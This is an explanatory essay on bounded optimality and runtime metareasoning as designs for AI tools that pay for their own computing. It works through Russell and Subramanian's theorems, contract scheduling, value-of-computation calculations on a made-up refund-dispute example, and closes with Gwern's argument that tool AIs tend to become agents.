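# Bounded optimality and runtime metareasoning as designs for cost-limited AI tools

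## The design problem: a program that pays for its own computing

Bounded optimality is a standard for judging programs that run on limited hardware. A program meets it if no other program that the same hardware can run would score higher, on average, over the situations it will face. Metareasoning is reasoning about which computations to carry out and when to stop and act. Both ideas go back to the statistician I. J. Good and the economist Herbert Simon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Good noted in 1952 that applying the rules of rational behaviour takes time and effort, which real agents have an interest in limiting. Simon had already written in 1947 that an efficient choice is the one with the largest result for the resources available, which may not be the largest result overall. In their early work, both men kept expected utility (the value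 of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability) as the measure of a good choice.

Anyone who builds an AI tool and pays for its computing faces this problem. Suppose an online shop pays for each unit of computing used by a service that answers customers' questions. A short run, in which a language model reads the question and writes a reply, costs one cent. In a long run, which costs ten cents, the model also fetches the customer's order history, checks its draft against the shop's rules and rewrites it. The designer can tune one procedure on last month's questions and run it on everything that arrives, or she can write a program that decides how much computing to use on each question. The second option can avoid using as much computing on "when do you open?" as on a disputed refund, but the shop must also pay for the computing used to make each decision.

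Two terms will recur. The *machine* is the fixed hardware and interpreter on which a program runs, with its limits of speed and memory. The *task environment* is the range of situations the program will meet, with their probabilities and the measure of how well it does. For the shop, that measure has to include the computing bill. The philosopher Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, writes the value of a program π as

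V(π) = U(π) − C(π),

where U is how well the program does its job and C is what it spends on computing while doing it. A designer can also treat cost as a cap, by throwing out every program that exceeds the budget and comparing the rest on U alone. A price suits a tool that pays by the unit; a cap suits a program on a chip that the owner has already bought.

### Four standards of rationality

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) describes four things that "rational" could mean for a program, which differ mainly in what the designer is supposed to optimise.

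A *perfectly rational* agent takes, at every instant, the action with the highest expected utility given what it has observed. It need not be omniscient, because the expectation rests on its own beliefs. Formally, the designer looks for the best of all functions from observation histories to actions, including those that no program could compute in time. To meet this standard, the shop's service would have to send the best possible reply the moment a question arrived.

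No real system can do this outside trivial cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* gives the philosopher Christopher Cherniak's example of checking 140 logically independent beliefs for consistency. This means going through about 1.4 × 10^42 cases, which would take a very fast supercomputer 20 billion years. A shop's rulebook could easily hold 140 statements. The encyclopedia calls the 1.4 × 10^42 cases pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs make only 9,730 pairs. The figure matches 2^140, the number of ways to mark each belief true or false.

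Perfect rationality also leaves out the cost of thinking. In a 1967 draft, quoted in an older version of a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the statistician Leonard Savage imagined a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The theory would require that person to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could account for this cost. He suspected that the attempt would end in paradox, but he could not prove it.

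A program has *calculative rationality* if it eventually returns what would have been the right choice when it began. Russell and Subramanian's example is a chess program that finds the right move but takes 10^50 times too long. They add that a program that searches every line of play to its end does not play perfectly rational chess even in principle, because it ignores the possibility of losing on time. Similarly, a calculatively rational customer service program could decide a refund request correctly, but only after the customer had left for another company.

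An agent with *metalevel rationality* makes each decision by carrying out the sequence of computations that leads to the best result, counting the cost of those computations. This is Good's "type II" rationality (type I is perfect rationality), which he defined in 1971 as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Simon similarly wrote in 1976 of finding the best decision "net of computational costs".

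Metalevel rationality is a hard standard to meet, even though it seems to suit a tool that pays for its computing, because the program must also work out which computations are best. Suppose a customer asks why the shop charged her twice. The best computation may be a single look at the payment log, but to know in advance that this would settle the matter, the program would already need to know a good deal about the log, and finding that out takes computing. Russell and Subramanian observe that choosing the best computations is often harder than solving the original problem. They point out that metalevel rationality is defined over deliberations without limit, which repeats the mistake of defining perfect rationality over functions without limit.

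*Bounded optimality* concerns whole programs. Let $M$ be the machine, $L_M$ the set of programs it can run, and $\mathbf{E}$ the environments the program may meet. Then the bounded-optimal program is

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname{argmax}_{l \in L_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E}),$$

where $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ is the program's score in each environment, averaged according to the probabilities of the environments. Every delay and every wasted step is already in the score, because the score comes from what happens when the program actually runs on that machine. And some program always meets the standard. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold an enormous but finite number of programs, some of them play legal chess, and one or more of those will have the best expected results under tournament rules. Russell and Subramanian cheerfully admit that they cannot say which.

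The idea was a few years old by then. In *Bounded optimality*, Horvitz dates it to a 1987 conference paper of his and describes it as a calculation made at design time. The designer considers the whole sequence of challenges a system will meet, perhaps over its lifetime, and asks which settings of the parts under her control give the highest expected utility. Horvitz adds that different constraints on what the designer may change define different classes of bounded optimality, so "the best program" always means the best in some stated set.

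### Three ways to build the service

A *fixed procedure* carries out the same planned computation on every input unless something outside interrupts it. For example, the shop's designer might give every question the short run, or every question the long one. A fixed procedure can have many steps and can take months of testing to develop, but the designer finishes that work before the first customer writes in.

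A *compiled control rule* varies the computation from one question to the next, but the designer writes the rule, or a learning algorithm finds it, before use. The simplest version is a line of code that sends any message containing the word "refund" to the long run. A better one might be a small classifier, trained on last month's questions to spot those that the short run would get wrong. Simon's best-known proposal, *satisficing*, is also a compiled control rule. It considers options one at a time and takes the first that reaches a preset "aspiration level". A satisficing service would write as many drafts as it needed for one to score above a fixed threshold, such as 0.8, on some automatic check, and then send that draft.

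*Runtime metareasoning* means estimating, during the run, what further computation is worth, and acting on the estimate. The service first makes a short run. It then estimates how likely a long run is to turn a wrong reply into a right one, multiplies that probability by the value of a right reply, and subtracts the ten cents. It makes the long run only if the result is positive. Writers in this field call this result the *value of computation*.

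In the last two designs, unlike in fixed procedures, the program itself decides what or how much to compute on each input. Both designs are called *runtime self-direction*, and the part of a program that chooses which procedure to run is its *selector*. A compiled rule can be hard to distinguish from metareasoning, since a classifier's output may resemble an estimate of value. One way to tell them apart is to consider what happens if the price of computing doubles. A metareasoning service that reads the current price will make fewer long runs, while the compiled rule will keep sending refund questions to the long run until somebody changes it.

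All three designs, or close relatives, appear in machine learning. Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning*, note that ordinary learning algorithms typically follow a fixed course with very few choice points at run time. Automated machine learning tools have the larger job of searching through many learning algorithms and settings for one that suits the data, usually under a time limit. One such tool, auto-sklearn, starts with the candidates that did well on earlier data sets, which is close to a rule compiled from experience. Another, ML-Plan, first explores new candidates and then re-examines the most promising. It reasons during the run about when to switch, based on the data and what it has tried so far. Hüllermeier and colleagues count both as metareasoning in a broad sense, but their impression is that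 existing tools do not do it in a provably optimal way.

### A standard and a technique

Bounded optimality is a standard that applies to every program the machine can run, including programs that reason about their own reasoning, so a designer doesn't have to choose between it and metareasoning. Russell and Subramanian call metareasoning a technique. Hüllermeier and colleagues similarly describe it as a specific architecture that divides a program into an object level, which solves the problem, and a meta-level, which monitors and controls the solving. A program built this way may or may not be the best one its machine can run.

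Some arithmetic makes the point concrete. Suppose four questions in five are easy and the rest are hard, and a right reply is worth 50 cents to the shop. The short run gets 95% of easy questions right and 40% of hard ones. The long run gets 96% and 90%. (All of these figures are made up.)

| Design | Right replies | Worth per question | Computing per question | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short run on everything | 84% | 42.0¢ | 1.0¢ | 41.0¢ |
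| Long run on everything | 94.8% | 47.4¢ | 10.0¢ | 37.4¢ |
| Short run if easy, long run if hard, with free and faultless sorting | 94% | 47.0¢ | 2.8¢ | 44.2¢ |

The best fixed procedure, a short run on everything, earns 41 cents a question, and perfect sorting would add 3.2 cents before the cost of sorting. If the selector is a classifier that costs a tenth of a cent and makes no mistakes, the compiled rule earns 44.1 cents. If the program instead spends four cents on every question estimating what a long run would be worth, it earns 40.2 cents even when its estimates are perfect, which is less than the short run earns. Either kind of program can meet the same standard, depending on prices, the mix of questions and how well the selector can tell the questions apart.

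Icard reaches the same conclusion from philosophy. Agents constantly face the choice between thinking further and acting at once, and a designer can simply "hard-wire" a solution. Explicitly weighing the two options may do better, but only if the improvement outweighs the extra computation. When the selection step takes a lot of computation, one would presumably prefer a simpler program that skipped it. Icard also stresses that V(π) is an assessment of the program from outside. The program need not represent the formula, let alone try to maximise it, which is his answer to the old worry that deciding how to decide starts an infinite regress.

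So evidence that metareasoning works well in some tool is not evidence against bounded optimality, and proving that a fixed program is bounded-optimal does not by itself count against metareasoning. Horvitz's qualification matters here. The simplest of Russell and Subramanian's theorems considers only fixed sequences of decision procedures, so the best program had to be a fixed sequence. Russell also did not think that the best programs would do without metareasoning altogether. According to a student's summary (Furcy 1999), a chapter of Russell and Eric Wefald's earlier book *Do the Right Thing* mainly recommends that a bounded-optimal agent combine four kinds of architecture, both for the task itself and for the metareasoning about it.

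Russell and Subramanian remark in a footnote that metalevel rationality coincides with bounded optimality when the designer builds the agent for a single decision in a single situation. If the service will only ever answer one question, choosing a program means choosing one course of computation and one reply, which is the choice that metalevel rationality concerns. Taken literally, the best program for a single known question just prints the right answer, and the shortest deliberation that ends in that answer is hardly longer. Russell and Subramanian allow that Good and Simon may have meant the search for a design that limits the computation spent on deliberation in general. But both men wrote as though the task was to find the right deliberation for each decision.

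The two standards differ for the shop's service because it will answer thousands of questions. Russell and Subramanian find it hard to see how an agent that is rational in Good's second sense could ever justify a less than ideal computation when each decision is considered separately. Someone choosing a program for all the questions can justify one. The short run handles a disputed refund poorly, but it can still be part of the best program if telling disputed refunds from the rest would cost more than 3.2 cents a question.

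## The case for the best fixed program

Russell and Subramanian defined the best program and, for one simple kind of machine, worked out what it looks like. That program does not reason about its own computation.

The argument starts with an agent seen from outside. At each tick of a clock, the agent receives a percept (whatever its inputs deliver) and produces an action, which may be to do nothing. Its *agent function* f maps each possible history of percepts to an action. If the shop's service takes eight seconds to write a reply, its agent function gives "do nothing" eight times, once for each second, before it gives the reply.

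An agent function is only a description of behaviour. To get the behaviour, someone has to write a program l and run it on a machine M. At each tick the machine takes the program, its internal state and the latest percept, carries out a limited number of instructions, and returns a new internal state and an action. Running l on M therefore yields one particular agent function, Agent(l, M), with every delay in it. The functions that some program can produce in this way make up the *feasible set*:

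$$\text{Feasible}(M) = \{ f : f = \text{Agent}(l, M) \text{ for some } l \in L_M \}.$$

The set of functions feasible on M is much smaller than the set of computable functions. A function is computable if some program eventually returns the right output, but it is feasible on M only if some program running on M returns that output at the right moment. For example, the correct ruling on every disputed refund may well be computable, but producing each ruling within one second of the complaint is probably not feasible on any machine the shop can rent.

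Next comes the score. An environment E consists of a set of states, a rule for how actions change them, and a filter that settles what the agent can perceive. An agent function and an environment together fix one history of states, and the designer's utility function U assigns a number to that history. This number is V(f, E). A program's score is the score of the function it produces:

$$V(l, M, E) = V(\text{Agent}(l, M), E).$$

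The bounded-optimal program l_opt is the one in L_M with the highest average score. Perfect rationality uses the same environments and utility function, but its candidates include agent functions that nobody could build.

Russell and Subramanian want to judge an agent first by what it does, and leave open whether it thinks at all. They cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who used a philosophy department's admission of doctoral students as his example, and agree with him that the best decision procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating.

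Choosing the best program instead of the best action can also change which behaviour counts as best. In the prisoners' dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. When players with unlimited reasoning play a fixed number of rounds, betrayal is the only equilibrium. The game theorist Abraham Neyman found in 1985 that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if the players are simple automata whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. Russell and Subramanian count this as a bounded-optimality result in which the limit is on memory instead of speed.

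### One procedure, run once

Proving anything about the best program required a narrower problem, in which the agent's life is divided into episodes. Each episode ends with an action, after which the environment resets to a new random starting point. The total score is the sum over episodes, so a program that does better on the average episode does better overall. The shop's questions roughly fit this model, as long as the reply to one customer doesn't affect what the next one asks.

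The simplified machine has a library of decision procedures, each of which takes the input and recommends an action. The designer knows each procedure's run time t and its quality q, which is the expected reward from carrying out its recommendation at the start of an episode. A program is a fixed sequence of these procedures, which the machine runs in order on the same input. When the deadline arrives or the sequence ends, the machine takes the action recommended by the highest-quality procedure that has finished.

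Theorem 1 covers a deadline that the designer knows. Acting early earns no bonus, and acting late has no effect. The score of a sequence of procedures is therefore the quality of the best one that finishes in time. That procedure would also finish in time and score the same if it ran alone, so no sequence can beat the best single procedure that fits within the deadline.

In Theorem 2 there is no deadline, but each second costs a fixed amount c. The whole sequence runs, and its score is

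$$V = \max_i q_i - c \sum_i t_i.$$

Removing every procedure except the best from a sequence leaves the first term unchanged, because only the best procedure counts towards it, and reduces the second, because the machine no longer runs the others. A single procedure is therefore at least as good as any sequence in which it is the best member, and among single procedures the one with the highest q − ct is optimal.

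Suppose the library holds a fast procedure with quality 0.5 that takes 2 seconds, a medium one with quality 0.8 that takes 5, and a slow one with quality 0.9 that takes 10. Their net scores at three prices are:

| Price per second | Fast (0.5, 2 s) | Medium (0.8, 5 s) | Slow (0.9, 10 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.75 | **0.80** |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | **0.55** | 0.40 |
| 0.12 | **0.26** | 0.20 | −0.30 |

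The best choice changes from the slow procedure to the medium one at a price of 0.02, and from medium to fast at 0.10. Above 0.25 even the fast procedure scores below zero, and the shop would do better to run nothing. No combination is best at any price. For instance, at 0.05, running the fast procedure and then the medium one scores 0.8 − 0.35 = 0.45, which is 0.10 less than the medium one scores alone, because the fast procedure takes two seconds and its answer isn't used.

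A change in price can change which procedure the designer should install, but it never gives her a reason to install a program that deliberates about which one to run. She knows q, t and c before the first input arrives, and at a given price the same procedure is best for every input. Even if the price changed from hour to hour, a list of the prices at which to switch procedures would be enough.

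Russell and Subramanian give lawyers' consultations and waiting taxis as everyday examples of a cost that rises at a fixed rate over time. They add that no real cost can rise this way forever, because utility has a finite range, but a straight line is a good approximation over short periods. The theorem also applies to the made-up shop in the last section if the designer knows only one average success rate for each run. In that case, she should give every question the short run.

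### Random deadlines

Fixed sequences of more than one procedure become useful when the designer doesn't know how much time the program will have. Russell and Subramanian assume that the designer knows the probability of each possible deadline, and that a signal, which they call a herald, reaches the program when the deadline comes. The program can then respond at once with the best answer it has. They set aside the harder case, in which no signal comes. They compare that case to polishing a paper for longer at the risk that someone else publishes first.

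With a random deadline, a program that runs only a slow procedure may have no answer when time runs out. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 20 seconds. The medium procedure, run alone, has a 0.75 chance of finishing in time, so it scores 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60. The fast and slow procedures each score 0.45 alone. If the program runs all three in order, the fast one finishes at 2 seconds, the medium one at 7 and the slow one at 17. The program then scores 0.5 if the deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds, 0.8 if it falls between 7 and 17, and 0.9 if it falls later. The average is 0.125 + 0.40 + 0.135 = 0.66, which is 10% more than the best single procedure scores.

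The general formula does the same sum. If T_i is the time at which the i-th procedure finishes, Q_i the best quality reached by then, and P(t) the probability that the deadline has come by time t, then

$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{m} [P(T_{i+1}) - P(T_i)]\, Q_i,$$

with P(T_{m+1}) set to 1, because after the last procedure the program keeps its answer. Russell and Subramanian illustrate the formula with procedures of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and a deadline spread evenly over 10 seconds. Their sequence scores 0.25. So does the middle procedure alone, and the example therefore shows how to apply the formula without showing any gain from a sequence.

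"Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents" proves that at least one best sequence of procedures runs in increasing order of quality. If a worse procedure follows a better one, its answer will never be used, so the designer can remove it without loss. Adding a better procedure at the end can never lower the score, because the earlier answers remain available while it runs.

That second result holds only if there is no penalty for the extra seconds. In the example, the slow procedure at the end adds 0.015 to the expected score and uses four more seconds on average, so the designer should drop it if the penalty is more than about 0.004 per second. Russell and Subramanian treat time costs and random deadlines as separate cases. For a tool that is penalized for each second and may also be interrupted, the best sequence would often be shorter than the one their method for random deadlines gives.

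The ordering result narrows the search for the best sequence to 2^n candidates, since each of n procedures may be included or left out. For 40 procedures, that is about a trillion. Russell and Subramanian avoid checking them all by filling in a table. Each entry holds the score of the best sequence that ends with a given procedure at a given time. Adding a procedure that finishes at time t raises the score by the improvement in quality multiplied by the chance that the deadline comes after t. The work grows with n² times the total run time of the library. For uniformly and exponentially distributed deadlines, they found faster methods whose work grows only with n² or n³. The designer does this computation once, before the program goes into service.

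### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian tested the method on a simulated mail sorter. The machine has to read the postcode on each letter and send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. A letter scores 1 in the right bin and 0 in a wrong one. The program can also send a letter to a reject bin, which takes no time and scores no less than a wrong bin. A real sorter described in 1992 used one neural network on a chip, and Russell and Subramanian wanted to know whether several networks in sequence would do better.

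They assumed a library of 40 networks with run times from 1 to 40 seconds. A network that ran for t seconds read the postcode correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t), which is about 59% after one second, 83% after two and 99% after five. They compared the best sequence with three simpler programs: the best single network, a network that finished in time for half the letters, and a faster one that finished in time for 90%. All three programs began by setting rejection as the default.

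The best sequence and the best single network both peaked at about 6 letters a minute, where the sequence was about 7% ahead. The two rules of thumb did worse. The 90% network performed poorly when letters came every three seconds or faster, but matched the best single network at slower rates. The 50% network matched it only when letters came every two seconds or faster, and did far worse once the average gap passed five seconds. When letters came slowly, the sequence gained mainly by rejecting fewer of them, since a quick network had usually produced an answer even if the next letter came early.

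In a second experiment, they kept the average gap at 20 seconds but made the gaps more variable. The sequence's score barely changed, and its lead over the best single network grew. They concluded that a bounded agent would benefit from a range of default behaviours, from crude to sophisticated.

The 7% gain is attractive because it required no extra hardware. But the accuracy curve was assumed and the networks did not exist, so the figure illustrates the theory and does not measure real sorting. It also comes from a setting in which a program incurs no penalty for running a quick network before a slow one. And though the program responds to the arrival of the next letter, it runs the same networks in the same order whether the current letter's address is typed or smudged.

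### A program for any deadline

Designing the best sequence requires knowing how likely each deadline is. Russell and Subramanian also describe a program that works without this knowledge but needs a faster machine.

They first relax the standard. A program is *asymptotically bounded-optimal* if there is some constant k such that, in all sufficiently complex environments, it does at least as well on a machine k times faster as any other program does on the original machine. They compare worst cases, but also define a version for averages. Computer scientists allow the same slack when they ignore constant factors in a sorting method's run time. Theorem 8 shows that in tasks where a program must return a correct solution and faster is better, the asymptotically bounded-optimal programs are exactly those that are optimal in the ordinary theory of algorithms.

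A *universal* program meets this relaxed standard across a family of tasks that rank the possible actions the same way and differ only in how time matters. Russell and Subramanian build one using a method proposed in *Composing Real-Time Systems* (Russell and Zilberstein, 1991), which turns programs that need to know their deadline into programs that can be stopped at any moment. The universal program runs the best program for a deadline of 1 unit of time, then the best for 2 units, then for 4, 8 and so on.

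The doubling explains the size of the speed-up. Runs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 units take 15 units in all. If an interruption comes just before the run of 8 ends, almost 15 units have passed and the longest completed run is 4 units, a little over a quarter of the elapsed time. At any moment after the first run, the program has completed a run at least a quarter as long as the elapsed time, so a machine four times faster makes up the loss. This assumes that each component is the best for its deadline. If the components are only within a factor k of the best, the machine must be 4k times faster for the guarantee to hold.

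No other schedule on a single processor has a better worst case. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) and related papers call the factor the acceleration ratio. The 2025 paper adds that, under very mild assumptions, only doubling schedules achieve a ratio of 4. *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (2020) interprets the ratio as the processor speed an interruptible program needs to match one given its deadline in advance.

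Information about the deadline reduces the loss. In *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, Zilberstein et al. worked out the best order of runs both with and without probabilities for the deadline. In *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice*, Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues (2024) examined how much a forecast helps if the designer keeps the worst-case factor of 4. A correct forecast of the exact moment of interruption lowers the factor to 2, because the designer can shift the schedule so that a long run ends just then. If the interruption comes a moment early, that run is lost and the factor returns almost to 4. With a probability distribution over deadlines, the designer can guarantee an average factor of about 2.77. For the least helpful distribution, the factor rises only gradually as the forecast becomes less accurate.

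With the earlier fast, medium and slow procedures, and deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds, the universal program runs nothing, then fast, fast again, medium and slow. On a machine four times faster, it has the medium answer after 2.25 seconds and the slow one after 4.75. The best sequence on the original machine takes 7 and 17 seconds to reach the same answers. Without the faster machine, the universal program scores 0.62 when the deadline is spread evenly over 20 seconds, 6% less than the best sequence. The factor of four guards against interruption at the worst moment, and the average loss can be much smaller.

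Russell and Subramanian found that the universal program in their mail sorter beat the best sequence in both throughput and accuracy at every arrival rate they tried. This is unsurprising, because the universal program ran on a machine four times as fast.

When a signal announces the deadline, the universal program stops. If nothing announces the deadline, or if there is no deadline but the result loses value over time, the program needs a stopping test. Russell and Subramanian give it an aspiration level, the quality that the best program for that particular deadline or rate of loss would reach, and it stops after the first run that reaches this level. The satisficing service in the last section scored each draft, whereas this test uses the known average quality of a procedure. The program therefore stops at the same point on every input, and someone has to supply a new level when the rate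 of loss changes enough to matter.

The speed-up is an expense for a tool that pays for its computing. At a price of 0.05 a second, the aspiration level is 0.8, and the universal program needs nine seconds of work at the original speed to reach it. On a machine four times faster at the same price per second, the program nets 0.69, compared with 0.55 for the medium procedure alone. But if a second on the faster machine costs four times as much, the work costs 0.45 and the program nets 0.35, so a designer who knows her price would do better to install the medium procedure.

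### Learning the parts

So far the designer has had a library of procedures with known qualities. Theorem 7 covers the case in which she has to learn the procedures and their qualities from experience. A learning algorithm produces one procedure for each possible run time and estimates its quality from training episodes. The designer then assembles a program from these procedures as before, treating the estimates as correct.

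If each learned procedure is at most ε worse than the best possible one with the same run time, and each quality estimate is off by at most ε_q, then the finished program scores at most ε + 2ε_q below the bounded-optimal one. The estimation error counts twice because it can make the best available program look worse than it is and a poorer one look better. With ε = 0.02 and ε_q = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.04.

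The guarantee holds only with a certain probability, because the training episodes may be unrepresentative. Russell and Subramanian put it above 1 − m(δ + δ_q), where m is the number of procedures in the bounded-optimal program, δ is the chance that a learned procedure misses its bound, and δ_q is the same chance for an estimate. With three procedures and both chances at 1%, that gives 94%. That looks too high. The designer may choose any procedure in the library, so all the estimates have to be good, including those for procedures that the best program leaves out. With a library of 40, adding up the chances of error in the usual way guarantees only 57%. More training data would fix this, and the bound on the loss is unaffected.

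The theorem takes the run times and deadline probabilities as given and requires the mix of episodes to stay the same. Russell and Subramanian offer it mainly to illustrate how learning can approach a bounded-optimal design. For a shop, it supports the ordinary practice of testing several procedures on last month's questions, estimating how well each one does, and installing the best one, though the guarantee no longer holds if the mix of questions changes.

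### One average for every input

These results depend on the assumption that each procedure has a single known average quality and that the program can't sense anything about the particular input that would help it choose. Russell and Subramanian note in a footnote that the quality of an answer in their model depends only on how long the procedure runs, not on how complex the input is.

Their machine's restriction to fixed sequences matters, but under a known deadline or a fixed time cost, the fixed program would still win without it, as long as the assumption about quality held. Suppose the designer adds a selector that picks a procedure for each input. The selector can't tell one input from another, so its picks are no better matched to the inputs than random ones would be. Their average quality, after costs, can't exceed that of the best single procedure, and the selector itself takes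 time. Deliberating at runtime can't improve on the designer's choice, because the designer already had all the relevant information.

Real inputs and procedures usually provide more information than the model uses. A network that reads postcodes can output its confidence in each digit, and the run could end after one second if that confidence is high. A long, angry message about a refund is easy to distinguish from a question about opening hours, but the model can't represent what the shop could gain from sorting its questions because it gives each run one success rate for all of them. Ignoring such differences can waste a lot of computing time. *Looped Actor* (2026) constructs a task in which any optimal policy with a fixed run time must spend as long on the easy inputs as on the hardest.

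The definition of bounded optimality doesn't share this limitation, since it covers every program the machine can run, but Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that their theorems cover few of those programs. They say they have exhibited only very simple agents, and they expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve among more varied programs. They leave open the cases where one procedure can use another's results, where actions affect later episodes, and where an agent does its own learning. If a learning agent's program is too small to hold one design that works well throughout, it may have to keep rewriting itself as its current design becomes obsolete.

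Their list of further work also includes search programs, such as chess programs that explore a tree of possible moves. Such a program could make a metalevel decision at each step about which position to examine next, if any. Each step provides information about the current game that the designer could not have had when she wrote the program.

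## The case for deciding at run time what to compute

Russell and Eric Wefald had already worked out how a program could make such decisions in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). They treat a computation as an action, because it takes time and may change which move the program then plays. A program can therefore estimate a computation's value and compare it with the alternatives, one of which is to stop computing and act.

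*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea to 1968, when James Matheson borrowed it from the theory of how much information is worth to a decision maker and Good independently proposed it for chess. Russell and Wefald later modeled the whole sequence of decisions about what to compute and used the model to control search in the board game Othello.

As Furcy summarises it, the argument for deciding at run time what to compute requires that computations differ in expected value and that the program can learn or predict the differences. The fixed-program theorems rule out this condition.

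### The value of a computation

Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning*, summarises the chapter on this subject in Russell and Wefald's book. The value of a computation S is

$$V(S) = U([S]) - U([\alpha]).$$

Here α is the action that looks best now, and U([α]) is the utility of the situation that results from taking it immediately. [S] is the situation after the program has carried out S. If the program then acts immediately, U([S]) is the utility of taking α_S, the action that looks best after S, given that time has passed and more money has been spent.

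It's often convenient to separate the benefit from the cost:

$$V(S) = \Delta(S) - TC(|S|), \qquad \Delta(S) = U(\alpha_S) - U(\alpha).$$

Δ(S) is how much the computation S improves the choice of action, ignoring delay. |S| is the length of the computation, and TC, the time cost, is the value lost by taking that long. The two terms can be separated only if delay lowers the value of every action equally. If someone thinks for a minute and misses a train, "take this train" loses its value while "take the next one" is as good as before. A shop that pays for computing by the unit is an easier case, since the bill is the same whichever reply the service sends.

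The program can't know α_S before it has done the computation, so it has to average over the possible results. If û_i is its present estimate of what option i is worth, and û_i^S is its estimate after S, then

$$\mathbb{E}[V(S)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \hat{u}_i^{S}\big] - \max_i \hat{u}_i - TC(|S|).$$

The first term is the expected value of the option that will look best after the computation, and the second is the value of the option that looks best now. As long as the program's estimates are consistent, the first term is never smaller than the second, because the program can always keep its present choice. The two are equal when no possible result would change that choice, in which case the computation uses resources without improving the decision.

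Under Liu's ideal rule for using the formula, the program keeps running the available computation with the highest value until every value is negative, then takes the action that looks best.

### A disputed refund

Suppose a customer of the online shop claims a parcel never arrived, and the service can pay the refund or refuse it. Compared with paying, refusing gains the shop 60 cents if the claim is false and loses it 100 cents in future business if the claim is true (these figures are made up too). At first the two possibilities are equally likely, so refusing is worth 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 100 = −20 cents, and the service should pay.

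For 10 cents, a language model can read the order record and give a verdict that is right four times in five. Half the time, the verdict will go against the customer. The chance that the claim is false then rises to 80%, and refusing is worth 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 100 = 28 cents. The other half of the time, the service pays the refund, as it would have without the reading. The reading therefore raises the expected value from zero to 14 cents, a gain of 4 cents after its cost.

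The service could then pay for a second reading, whose errors are independent of the first's. If the first verdict went against the customer, the second will match it 68% of the time, and a match raises the value of refusing to 50.6 cents. Otherwise the two verdicts cancel out and the service goes back to paying. The average is 34.4 cents, only 6.4 cents more than the service expects without the second reading, so the reading isn't worth the 10 cents it costs. If the first verdict favoured the customer, a second reading can't change the decision.

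| Situation | Chance the claim is false | Best choice now | Value now | Value after one more reading | Net value of the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No readings yet | 50% | Pay | 0¢ | 14.0¢ | **+4.0¢** |
| One verdict against the customer | 80% | Refuse | 28.0¢ | 34.4¢ | −3.6¢ |
| One verdict for the customer | 20% | Pay | 0¢ | 0¢ | −10.0¢ |

At this price the rule leads to one reading for every dispute, and a fixed procedure that always makes one reading would earn the same 4 cents without paying for any estimates. At 5 cents a reading, the service should make a second reading after a verdict against the customer, but not otherwise. This earns 9.7 cents per dispute, compared with 9.0 for always making one reading and 7.2 for always making two. The shop should therefore spend at most 0.7 cents per dispute on control. Since the numbers in this example are the same for every dispute,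 the designer could work out the rule in advance. Estimating afresh makes more sense when the sums at stake and the chance of a false claim vary between customers.

### Looking one step ahead

The calculation above treated each reading as though it would be the last, which Russell and Wefald call the single-step assumption. Hay and colleagues call programs that rely on it *myopic*, and note that such programs tend to stop too early, because changing the decision often takes more than one computation.

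The refund dispute shows how this happens. Suppose a reading costs 2 cents and the first verdict favoured the customer. One more reading can't change the decision, so its value under the myopic rule is −2 cents and the service pays the refund. But two more verdicts against the customer would bring the chance of a false claim back to 80%. This happens 16% of the time and is worth 28 cents when it does, or 4.5 cents on average. The service needs the second of these readings only if the first goes against the customer, so the average cost is 2.6 cents. The plan is therefore worth almost 2 cents after costs.

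*Learning to select computations* (2017) gives the definition that avoids this mistake. The value of a computation is the expected improvement from carrying it out and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of the whole sequence. The myopic value is easier to calculate, and Hay and colleagues prove that a program using it may stop too early but never too late, because the optimal program would compute further whenever the myopic one would.

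They also prove that an optimal program's expected number of computations is at most the value of knowing the truth for certain divided by the cost of one computation. Certainty about the customer's claim would be worth 30 cents, so the service should average no more than three readings at 10 cents each, or 15 at 2 cents each. A particular dispute can still take more readings. At 2 cents, every pair of conflicting verdicts puts the service back where it began, so it has the same reason to read again. Ten such pairs in a row would occur about once in 90,000 disputes.

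The formula also applies to choosing between computations. Hay and colleagues give an example with three options. The first is worth 1.5 or −1.5, the second 0.25 or 1.75, and the third has a known value. The program can learn the exact value of the first or the second, but doing so subtracts 0.2 from its total. If the third option is worth nothing, the program should examine the first, because the second is already its choice and finding that it had the lower value would leave nothing better to switch to. If the third option is worth 1, the program should examine the second, because it could switch to the third if the second turned out to be worth 0.25. So the designer can't rank the computations by usefulness and have the program work down the list, because which one is worth most depends on the other options in the case at hand.

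### Gwern's argument from efficiency

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen makes a broader claim in response to Holden Karnofsky, who suggested that advanced AI could remain a tool. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for a person to accept or ignore. An agent would carry out the best action itself.

Gwern gives two reasons to expect agents to displace tools. The first is economic, since people want results and a tool's advice is only a means to them. The second, which matters more for designing a cost-limited tool, is that the methods by which a system learns to act can also teach it what to compute, for how long and on which data. He argues that a tool with these abilities will give better answers with less computing.

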